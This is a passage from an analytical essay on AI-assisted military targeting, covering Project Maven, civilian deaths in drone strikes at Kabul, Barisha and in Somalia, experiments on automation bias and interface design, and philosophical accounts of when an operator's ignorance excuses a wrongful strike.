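Some members of the Maven team make a stronger claim. One, quoted by Kraus, wrote that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone video. (Google employees protested the company's work on Maven in 2018. Google decided not to renew its contract, but its algorithms supported the project until the contract ended in 2019.) Software that could recognise children might have flagged the child at the compound two minutes before the launch, without the delay of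 a chat message. But the strike cell had already followed the wrong car for eight hours. Software that detects cars would have helped it follow that car more reliably, but it would not have shown that the driver was an aid worker.

### A van at Barisha

The raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, shows that people can misinterpret an object that a filter has correctly detected. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces attacked his compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

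The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Two died, and the third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. He said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The Pentagon maintained that the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the Pentagon's confidential report on the strike, which reporters sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van turn onto the road towards the compound, where other troops were standing 344 metres ahead. The van drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. An aircraft then fired across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of it. At 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot thought a secondary explosion showed the van was carrying weapons, but investigators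 could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended compiling any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had done so.

The software found a van at Barisha that people had overlooked. But the category "vehicle" applies whether a van carries fighters or olive pickers. The detection alerted the commander to a possible threat but gave no information about the passengers, and the commander had very little time to get any. A force that scores its filter only on whether it finds vehicles would count Barisha as a success.

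It is unclear how much Maven contributed to the deaths. The van was driving towards American troops, who might have noticed it within seconds and reacted the same way even without Maven. NPR later reported that the Pentagon was investigating the case again, but according to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A few incidents can't show whether filters reduce or increase civilian deaths overall. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, by comparing Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before that date with those from the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row follows from them.

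| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. A filter that finds targets faster can therefore increase total civilian deaths even if each strike becomes no more dangerous to civilians.

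But the comparison can't show that Maven caused either change, because American rules for strikes loosened at about the same time, and that could explain the whole increase. President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted earlier restrictions (The Intercept, 2019). Those restrictions had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. A participant quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, including the absence of civilians, and that commanders required less in Africa.

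The date of Maven's arrival is also a poor measure of its use. If the special operators disconnected the software at first, as Manson reports, some strikes in the "after" period probably took place without it. The looser rules also applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the old rules from the new ones.

The casualty counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, which makes it hard to tell who carried out a strike. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the campaign since 2007, counting only declared or likely American actions with reasonably good reporting or official confirmation. American forces had admitted five. The new analysis gives a total of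 at least 104 deaths for its two periods, more than the archived minimum of 91 for all years, so it probably includes less certain cases or newer evidence. The first period had only 64 strikes, so chance alone could also produce a change from 1 in 7 to slightly more than 1 in 5.

The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. As Bot Mutiny notes, the article also accepts that other factors contributed to the rise in civilian deaths. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somali figures don't support that claim, but they can't refute it, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the same rules without the software.

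A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules, but the military would have to record which strikes used it. Weeks after American airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped to identify the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, died in those strikes, and that Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI use in them.

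## How symbols, options and advice on the screen shape judgement

After software or an analyst has picked out a person for the operator's attention, the interface has to show that person. Suppose a man is walking home through a village with his eight-year-old son beside him and a spade over his shoulder. The interface could show him in at least five ways.

| Form | What the operator still gets | What the operator loses |
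|---|---|---|
| Daylight video | His build, clothes and gait, the boy, perhaps the outline of the spade | His name, his purpose, anything outside the frame |
| Heat image | Two warm figures walking together, one of them smaller | Colours and markings, and the spade if it is as cool as the ground |
| Map symbol | His position, his direction and the side somebody has assigned him to | The boy, the spade and the way he walks |
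| The label "possible fighter" | Somebody's conclusion | The evidence for it |
| A score of 0.87 | How well he matches one of the software's categories | What matched, and what else could explain it |

The forms lower in the table are quicker to read, so an operator can keep track of more people with symbols than with video. Symbols can also carry facts that a picture leaves unclear. At Minab, the word "school" on the planners' map would have been more useful than a sharper satellite image. But a designer may keep the facts needed to hit a target and drop those needed to decide whether to hit it. A position and a direction are enough to hit the man with the spade, while deciding whether to hit him also requires knowing about the boy. Longo treats choices about visualisation as morally sensitive because they affect what operators can notice and care about.

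Sometimes a display leaves out a number that operators need. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board, partly because the crew thought it was descending towards them when it was climbing. Cummings (2006) points out in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing. The controllers had to work this out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper.

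### Sparing the operator distress

Watching people die on video is stressful, and one proposed remedy is to replace the video with abstract images. This would be technically easy because the scene already reaches the operator as digital data. Some ethicists of technology warn that it would dehumanise the people on the ground, since the operator would see a symbol disappear where a person had died. In their most extreme scenario, which is speculative, operators kill real people while thinking they are playing a computer game. They accept that some relief from stress is desirable, because frightened and angry soldiers are more likely to mistreat civilians, but they want operators to remain vividly aware of what is at stake while staying calm.

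Cummings, who also co-wrote the study with four simulated drones described earlier, calls the underlying problem a "moral buffer". This is psychological distance, created by an interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people detach themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for suspending one's own moral standards in order to behave reprehensibly. A moral buffer can make disengagement easier, but a well-meaning operator can also have one without noticing.

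A buffer can hide the victim or make the computer seem to be the one deciding. Cummings illustrates the second with APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors, but an overworked doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. She also criticises a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog could make planning certain death feel like a leisure activity, but she has no data on whether it affected anyone.

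To explain the effect of hiding the victim, she relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to another person. When they could see that person, 70% refused to go on, compared with 35% when they could not. Milgram compared the volunteers who could not see the person to a bombardier who knows that his weapons cause suffering but whose knowledge is "divested of affect", or without emotion.

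These figures don't transfer directly to drones. The volunteers in Milgram's remote condition could not see the victim, but a drone crew thousands of miles away may watch one for hours. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about hiding victims from operators than about distance itself. On that reading, an operator who sees only map symbols resembles the remote volunteers more than an operator with good video does.

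Coeckelbergh likewise thinks that killing is easier when a person is only "a dot on a screen" than when detailed video shows his life. One drone operator he quotes used to drop bombs without knowing whom he hit. With drones, he watched his targets play with their children, and after a strike he saw the bodies carried out and women mourning. A veteran F-15 pilot described drone combat as "more up close and personal" than flying a manned aircraft.

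Coeckelbergh emphasises seeing faces. At the 10 centimetres per pixel used in earlier examples, a face is about two pixels wide, so crews must get most of their sense of a person from his routines and the people he spends time with. A map symbol would show neither. Some of the reactions Coeckelbergh describes came after the strike, so they could affect only later decisions.

### Knowing a fact and feeling its weight

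Milgram's bombardier knows that people will suffer, and more information might not change how he feels about it. A drone operator could correctly report two children in a courtyard and give them no more thought than two parked cars. The Predator crew at Uruzgan heard that there were children beside the vehicles and treated the report mainly as an obstacle to a strike.

A crew can also feel strongly about people it knows little about, and these feelings can even push it towards killing. A crew that has just watched insurgents murder villagers, unable to stop them, may be too quick to fire at the next armed man it sees.

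Moral perception in de Greef and Leveringhaus's sense covers only knowledge, so an unmoved operator can still have it. She may lack a reason to use what she knows. If she knows children are present but doesn't let that affect her decision, more sensors, better relays or lower thresholds would do little to help. More vivid video might help her, but it might also upset a colleague who already took the children seriously.

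### When only one action is available

An interface can also restrict what operators do with their knowledge. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people recruited online, who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled an emergency, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

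All participants saw all six actions. Depending on their group, they could select any of the six or only four, two or one, because software greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct action was available in each of the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure before they rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

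The group with one selectable action differed from the other groups on every measure in the table below. The last column, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the share of variation in participants' ranks that was associated with the number of available actions.

| Outcome | People with one action, compared with the others | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | More | 47% |
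| Own moral responsibility | Felt less | 36% |
| Own part in causing the crash | Felt smaller | 21% |
| Time to decide | Shorter | 11% |
| Own knowledge | Felt less | 7% |

The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because the one available action was always right until the last round. More surprisingly, people with two actions were no more accurate than people with six. The software removed the least suitable actions first, so the most tempting mistake was probably still available to them. People with two, four and six actions felt about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

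People with one action felt that they knew slightly less, although all the groups watched the same videos. If anything, people with one action had been told more, since the software had marked five actions as unsafe. Perhaps people pay less attention to a situation when they have nothing to decide, or perhaps they just rate their own knowledge lower. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not test what participants actually knew.

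It is unclear whether participants also blamed the machine, as Cummings fears. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that judgements about the software's responsibility did not change, but their results include a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

These findings apply only partly to armed drones. The participants were not trained operators, nobody could get hurt, and a crash is an accident, whereas a strike is intended to kill. Most importantly, rejecting every action could not save the delivery drone, and participants rejected them all in fewer than 2% of decisions. An operator whose screen offers only "strike" can usually refuse, and then nobody dies from that strike. Because she has a real choice, she may feel more responsible than the participants did.

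That reassurance does not apply to a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it. Cummings describes the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. An operator who needs longer than that to check has no more real choice than the group with one action.

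### Following a machine that is guessing

Most drone interfaces leave the operator several options but recommend one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a recommendation, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert appeared. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment in which people monitored simple gauges with automated help. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission, even though they could have checked other indications that contradicted the advice.

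Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of possible destinations, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

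The robot's advice was random. The robot had described itself as fallible, but participants got no feedback, so they could not learn how bad the advice was.

| | Experiment 1, in a laboratory (135 people) | Experiment 2, online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Reversed course on firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
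| Correct before the advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 68% of cases when a talking humanoid gave a different one, and in 65% when a plain machine displayed one in a text box. Drone software that shows only a label could therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

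The task makes deference look worse than it was, so the result does not show that two-thirds of people would kill on a random machine's advice. The symbol had disappeared, so participants could not check who was right. They were barely more than half confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so it was reasonable to take its advice. They also resisted somewhat when it mattered, as they were less willing to change a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. It measures how much people defer when they are unsure and cannot check, a situation operators do face when they approve a target from a summary.

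### Experience and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could usually check the advice they were given. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. Participants had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look. After each answer, most received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random.

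They changed their answers 23% of the time. Holbrook's participants did so in about 30% and 35% of all rounds, including those in which the robot agreed, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures make them appear.

Horowitz and Kahn expected automation bias to be worst among people who knew a little about AI. Their model predicts that people with the least AI background would change their answers 20% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the last figure depends on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background. The measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower figure could mean either better judgement or more stubbornness.

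Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing by copying an adviser, so much of this "bias" may have been sensible.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In rounds with advice, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. The paper's main comparison uses lower figures, 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the easier rounds separately, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer, and concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

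In those rounds, the civilians followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9% of 1,592 trials. This figure may understate the effect of wrong advice, because the total seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with their first answer. Wrong advice could mislead them only when their first answer was right. If half the advice was wrong and half the first answers were right, this was possible in only a quarter of the trials, and the civilians gave up a correct answer in about 36% of those trials.

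Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and people who can identify an aircraft need advice less. The civilians came from nine countries, included more women and fewer science students, and took the survey three years earlier. Even if the cadets' training was the cause, it was "probably not representative of the average military right now", Horowitz told Defense One (2026).

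Holding people accountable may also help. Cummings cites a study in which people flying simulated aircraft made fewer errors of omission and commission, and performed better overall, when they had to justify their strategies and results. A moral buffer may therefore be weaker for an operator who expects to explain a decision afterwards.

### Rejecting advice that is right

The opposite error, known as algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes, where they say the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Cummings blames the display for the same disaster. Both explanations can be true, because crew members who have to calculate part of the information by hand can easily dismiss it even when it is correct.

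How often an operator should defer to the software depends on how accurate it is. Suppose an operator working alone judges correctly 70% of the time whether someone is a fighter, and that her errors are independent of the software's.

| How often the software is right | How often they disagree | Chance that the software is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 70% | 42% | 50% |
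| 90% | 34% | 79% |

If her only goal were to be right as often as possible, she should ignore the first system and always follow the third. Holbrook's participants had the first kind of system but mostly treated it like the third.

For a strike, however, being right as often as possible is the wrong goal. If the operator thinks the man is a civilian and the 90%-accurate system marks him as a fighter, there is still a 21% chance that he is a civilian. The law requires attackers to seek more information when in doubt, and this disagreement is a clear sign of doubt, so she should look again instead of choosing between her own judgement and the system's label.

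How operators should treat advice also depends on what it recommends. For the same reason that a filter needs separate thresholds for civilians and fighters, operators should be quick to act on warnings about civilians and slow to act on proposals to strike. The crew at Uruzgan did the opposite when it doubted the analysts' reports of children but accepted their reports of rifles. Advising operators to "trust the system less" would be a mistake if it also made them doubt warnings about civilians.

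### Time pressure

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase was due to time. It was also reasonable to rely more on advice when a feature was completely hidden.

People can defer to advice even without time pressure. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer, yet most of the time they changed it when the advice disagreed. Extra time helps only if the operator can still check something, for example by replaying a recording or calling an analyst.

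### Confidence scores

Operators can save time by checking only the detections with low confidence scores. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. Of 200 such detections, ten would be wrong. If the force moves to unfamiliar terrain and only 70% are right, 60 will be wrong, but the screen will still show 0.95. An operator who checks only scores below 0.9 will miss all 60.

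A calibrated score can also mislead an operator who takes it as the answer to a different question. In the district described earlier, a man of fighting age with a rifle had a 20% chance of being a fighter. If the software gives a 95% probability that such a man is holding a rifle, the chance that he is a fighter is still only about 20%, but an operator who sees 0.95 next to his image can easily read it as the chance that he is a fighter.

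Two of these experiments on advice tested a verbal equivalent of numerical scores, but none tested the scores themselves. In some rounds the researchers told participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that it was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the one still being tested. For the young civilians, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

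It was certainly more responsive, but the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets gained nothing by believing the description. A force that teaches operators to rely on assurances about testing must therefore make sure those assurances are true, because a false one could mislead well-trained people more than others. Marusich's participants likewise did worse when the display swapped the reliability labels of its sources.

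The wording of a system's advice may affect how much people trust it, even when it makes no claim about reliability. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which one version of a software agent reported what it "thinks" a target is, and another reported that it had "marked" the target. People distrusted the first version more, perhaps because "thinks" prompted them to ask why. The two versions also gave the agent different amounts of authority, so wording may not be the cause.

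Operators also become more confident when others agree with them, even if the agreement is uninformative. In Holbrook's study, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale after the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by eight or nine points.

Human sources can mislead in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former American platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two of his own Rangers were wounded. Three agreeing reports are much weaker evidence when everyone expects the enemy and interprets unclear movement accordingly than when each source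 could have contradicted the others. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

### The order in which advice arrives

Holbrook, Horowitz and Kahn all asked people for their own answer before giving them advice. Real interfaces often put a box and a label on the video before the operator has formed an opinion. Cummings compares automation bias to the primacy effect, the tendency to remember best the striking cues one sees first. If she is right, an early label should be even more persuasive than the late advice in these experiments, because the operator has no earlier judgement to defend. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't compare the two orders.

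Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied the effect of two successive pieces of advice about values rather than facts. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five answers to a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers.

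The adviser then recommended protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Since the scenario had not changed, many of the cadets seem to have been following whichever consideration they had heard last. That would be worrying in a drone crew, where the last input before a decision can easily come from a commander or an alert.

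But every cadet heard the advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their minds on reflection, or because they thought the researchers expected it. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers would have to give half the cadets the advice about civilian protection first.

### Which effects have been measured

Most of the evidence on the effects of advice and restricted options comes from simulations with volunteers and cadets. In several experiments, people often abandoned a correct answer when a machine contradicted them. How often they did so varied greatly with the task and their skill, so none of the percentages is a reliable estimate for drone crews. The finding that people feel less responsible when only one action is available is clear, but it comes from a single experiment.

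Claims about how abstraction affects willingness to kill rest mostly on argument rather than direct tests. Cummings extrapolates from Milgram, and Coeckelbergh relies on interviews. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (June 2026), a conference abstract, notes that researchers had yet to test the claim that technologies such as drones increase public support for force by dehumanising targets. It describes an experiment using images and text with a representative sample of Americans. Even a clear result would not show how operators use weapons, because the experiment concerns voters' attitudes.

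Researchers could test this directly by showing the same scenes to trained crews, as video to some and as map symbols to others, and giving both groups the same written list of who is present. If the crews who saw symbols approved more strikes but reported the number of children just as accurately, the two groups would differ in how much weight they gave the facts. If the crews who saw symbols reported the number less accurately, the symbols would have obscured it, and restoring it to the display might be enough to fix the problem.

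## When missing knowledge excuses an operator

An operator who kills a child without knowing he was there may have an excuse that an operator who saw him does not. Whether the excuse holds depends on why she didn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some influence on the outcome, been able to consider the likely consequences, and been free to act differently. The second, called the epistemic condition, covers what a person should have known as well as what she did know.

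Rooksby (2009) quotes a test by the philosopher Ronald Milo in *How to be a responsible slave*, a paper about people who work with expert computer systems. Under this test, ignorance excuses a person if she could not have avoided the act, given her ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance itself. If she could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, the ignorance is culpable.

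According to Devitt (2022), people who lack information are not blameworthy unless their own actions kept them from getting it. Suppose an operator mutes the analysts' chat because it annoys her, then misses their message about a child an hour later and fires. She had no way of knowing about the child when she fired, but she is to blame because she muted the chat. She only needed to foresee that muting it could hide a warning of this kind, not that this particular child would be there. If her commander had told her that the analysts had gone off duty, muting the chat would have been reasonable and she would be excused.

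### Three ways to miss the same child

Suppose three operators each strike a house where a five-year-old boy is sitting in the shade of the courtyard wall. None of them knows he is there, and each would hold fire if she did.

| What hid the boy | What the operator could have known when she fired | Who else could have known, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A camera too far away | That her picture could not rule out a child | The planner who chose the distance and angle, before the flight |
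| Nine video feeds at once | That the boy was there, if she had looked at the right screen | Whoever gave one person nine feeds could have known, when planning the shift, that she would miss a lot |
| A software filter | That the boy was there, but only from the raw video | The engineers and testers could have known, months earlier, that the filter would miss children like him |

The operator with the distant camera is not to blame for failing to recognise the boy, unless she could have moved it closer or asked for another. But she knows that her picture is poor and that seeing no child is weak evidence that none is there. She therefore has to argue that the strike was justified despite the risk that a child was there, and can't plead that she thought the courtyard was free of children. Devitt calls an action reckless when a person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and ignorance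 does not excuse recklessness.

The operator with nine feeds missed the boy, although one of them showed him clearly. A careful person could easily have missed him too with that many displays. If most careful people would have, it is unreasonable to blame her, and the better question is why one person had nine feeds. Her excuse is weaker if she volunteered for the extra feeds, or if she skipped a check for civilians to keep more drones in the air. It is stronger if her commander would have replaced her for refusing, because then he effectively made the choice.

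The operator with the filter probably has the best excuse. The software discarded its weak detection of the boy, so the courtyard looked empty to her. Unlike the operator with the distant camera, she may not have known that anything was missing. She loses much of this excuse if her training covered the filter's weakness in shade and she had time to open the raw video. If she raised the threshold herself to get rid of false alarms, the case resembles the muted chat, provided she understood that the setting could also remove children. She would not have learned this from a slider labelled "reduce clutter".

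The engineers' excuse depends on what others had already learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, which copied itself much faster than he expected. Such programs were new, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept the same excuse today. The first force whose filter misses children in shade may likewise have an excuse that later forces lack, at least if the first force tells the others about the failure.

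### Operators who feel detached from killing

The ethicists of technology who warned against replacing video with abstract images also argue that we cannot reasonably hold remote operators responsible for their decisions. In their view, a person is responsible only if she is fully aware of the consequences of what she does, and operators lose this awareness because game-like interfaces encourage them to see the enemy as less than human. The ethicists expect the problem to get worse as machines supply simplified pictures and moral advice and leave less time to decide, until operators merely monitor decisions they no longer control.

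This argument wrongly assumes that not feeling the weight of a killing is a way of not knowing about it. An operator can be numb to a child's death and still know that her missile will cause it. If numbness removed responsibility, the most callous operators would be the least blameworthy. Feeling less responsible, as people did in the Faas experiment when only one action was available, does not make a person less responsible either.

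The argument works better for the simplified picture. An operator who cannot find out which reports the software combined, what it discarded or how reliable the result is lacks knowledge in the ordinary sense, however much she cares about the people below. But this is true only of particular interfaces, so it doesn't excuse remote operators in general.

### Relying on a system the operator cannot check

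In the 1990s the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven developed an argument that doesn't depend on the user's feelings. In Rooksby's account, it starts from John Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert if she has good reason to believe what the expert claims but can't assess it herself. Most people depend on physicists in this way for the theory of relativity.

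Van den Hoven adds the idea of an "epistemic niche", a workplace that prevents people from questioning the expert. Nobody there can follow everything the computers are doing. Users must decide quickly and without outside help, and the software may contain errors that testing has not found. The usual ways of checking whether an expert is reliable therefore don't work. Van den Hoven calls someone who depends on a system in such a niche "epistemically enslaved". He concludes that she is not morally responsible for disasters that follow from the system's errors, because she cannot work out for herself what to do or justify it to others.

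An operator with ten seconds to veto a weapon's proposal fits this description well. The strike cell in Kabul fits it much less well, because it followed a car for eight hours and had time to look for evidence against its own theory.

Rooksby objects that this kind of dependence is extremely common, and that people depend on their mechanics and the makers of their power tools without losing moral responsibility. She also denies that users have to believe the system. A controller who can see a plane heading for a runway may believe that the runway is not clear, yet accept the computer's report that it is clear because the computer is usually right. The controller's defence is that it was reasonable to defer, rather than that she had no choice. The Vincennes disaster shows how such deference can go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the crews of two nearby American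 warships had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but did not dispute the Vincennes's identification because they assumed that its more advanced system had information they lacked.

Finally, Rooksby argues that a person who must accept false information often still has a choice about what to do with it. She cites a case in which French police shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. Even if they had to believe the computer, they could presumably have responded in a less deadly way.

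This example differs from most drone strikes. Shooting the driver would probably have been wrong even if he had stolen the car, so the computer's error does little to excuse the officers. But if software correctly labels a man as a fighter, striking him may well be lawful. An operator who trusts a false label may therefore do what would have been right if the label had been true. She can usually hold fire, but so can an operator given a correct label. Her responsibility depends less on whether she had another option than on whether she had reason to doubt the label and a way to check it.

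To avoid leaving nobody responsible, Van den Hoven proposed that anyone with a task also has a "meta-task responsibility" to make sure that conditions allow her to do it without causing harm. An operator could then not simply blame the system, because she should have made sure it was fit to use. Rooksby replies that this asks too much of individuals. Experts cannot guarantee that complex software is free of errors, and a junior employee can hardly be responsible for finding out whether her superiors have fed the software false information. Rooksby thinks the duty falls first on the organisation, which can assign it to people with the time, skill and authority to carry it out, but that users should still report oddities they notice and unnecessary time pressure.

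Rooksby's view seems right for most drone crews. But an organisation can assign the checking to somebody and then ignore what they find, and an operator who knows this has happened can no longer rely on the system as innocently.

### Are civilian deaths honest mistakes?

The Pentagon called the Kabul strike an honest mistake. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes are honest mistakes. They think blame depends on the attitudes a person's actions express. Someone who harms another person by accident can still show too little concern if a more concerned person would have checked.

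They extend this to institutions using the work of the political scientist Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents, which nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from "systemic collateral damage", which recurs because of the organisation's own rules and procedures. Part of her evidence is that civilian deaths rose and fell when American rules of engagement or procedures changed, so they can't all have been inevitable.

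Talbert and Wolfendale also draw on the philosopher Säde Hormio's account of how organisations fail to know things. An organisation may recognise a gap in its knowledge and know how to fill it, but not bother. Talbert and Wolfendale place the effects of drone surveillance on communities and problems with targeting algorithms in this category. An organisation may also have knowledge that it doesn't realise it has. The school at Minab seems to be an example, since American analysts had noticed the change years earlier but the planners' database did not show it.

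Talbert and Wolfendale propose a "Principle of the Moral Equality of Non-combatants" for judging whether a military cares enough about civilians. Under this principle, other things being equal, civilians in Afghanistan have as strong a claim not to be harmed as civilians in the United States. American forces should be at least as careful around Afghan civilians as American planners would expect an enemy to be around American civilians. For the Kabul strike, the test is whether American leaders would accept a foreign strike on an American family based on the same evidence.

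They almost certainly would not, but they would probably also condemn a foreign strike that was as careful as possible. People's demands of an enemy are therefore a poor measure of reasonable care. A fairer test would be whether the military takes the same precautions for foreigners near a target as it does for its own civilians or soldiers.

The claim that "few if any" deaths are honest mistakes is also hard to establish for individual strikes. Suppose ten of a force's strikes unexpectedly kill civilians, and a practical check that the force knew about but chose not to adopt would have prevented six of them. The force is to blame for rejecting the check, but the other four strikes could still be honest mistakes, and it may be impossible to tell which four. Crawford's evidence therefore supports blaming the institution more than it supports judging any one strike.

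Talbert and Wolfendale concede that a pilot may honestly and reasonably believe that a target is military, because she depends on reports and rarely knows why it was selected. Their conclusion is therefore harsher on the military as a whole than on many of its operators. But they also suggest tracing an operator's ignorance back to her decision to enlist, because someone who joins an organisation that she knows will deny her morally relevant information risks culpability. This could be fair to a recruit who has read the investigations and volunteers for the drone programme anyway. But the argument needs a limit, because every army withholds some information from its soldiers, and almost any soldier's ignorance would otherwise be culpable.

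### How much of the duty falls on designers

Under the proposed partnership architecture, in which human and machine each form their own view of the scene, designers bear part of the responsibility. An operator whose interface restricts what she can perceive can plead that she lacked the relevant facts. Designers should therefore minimise such restrictions, so that operators get the facts they need and cannot make that plea. Human and machine also have explicit "working agreements" about who does what, and the operator is responsible for the terms of hers.

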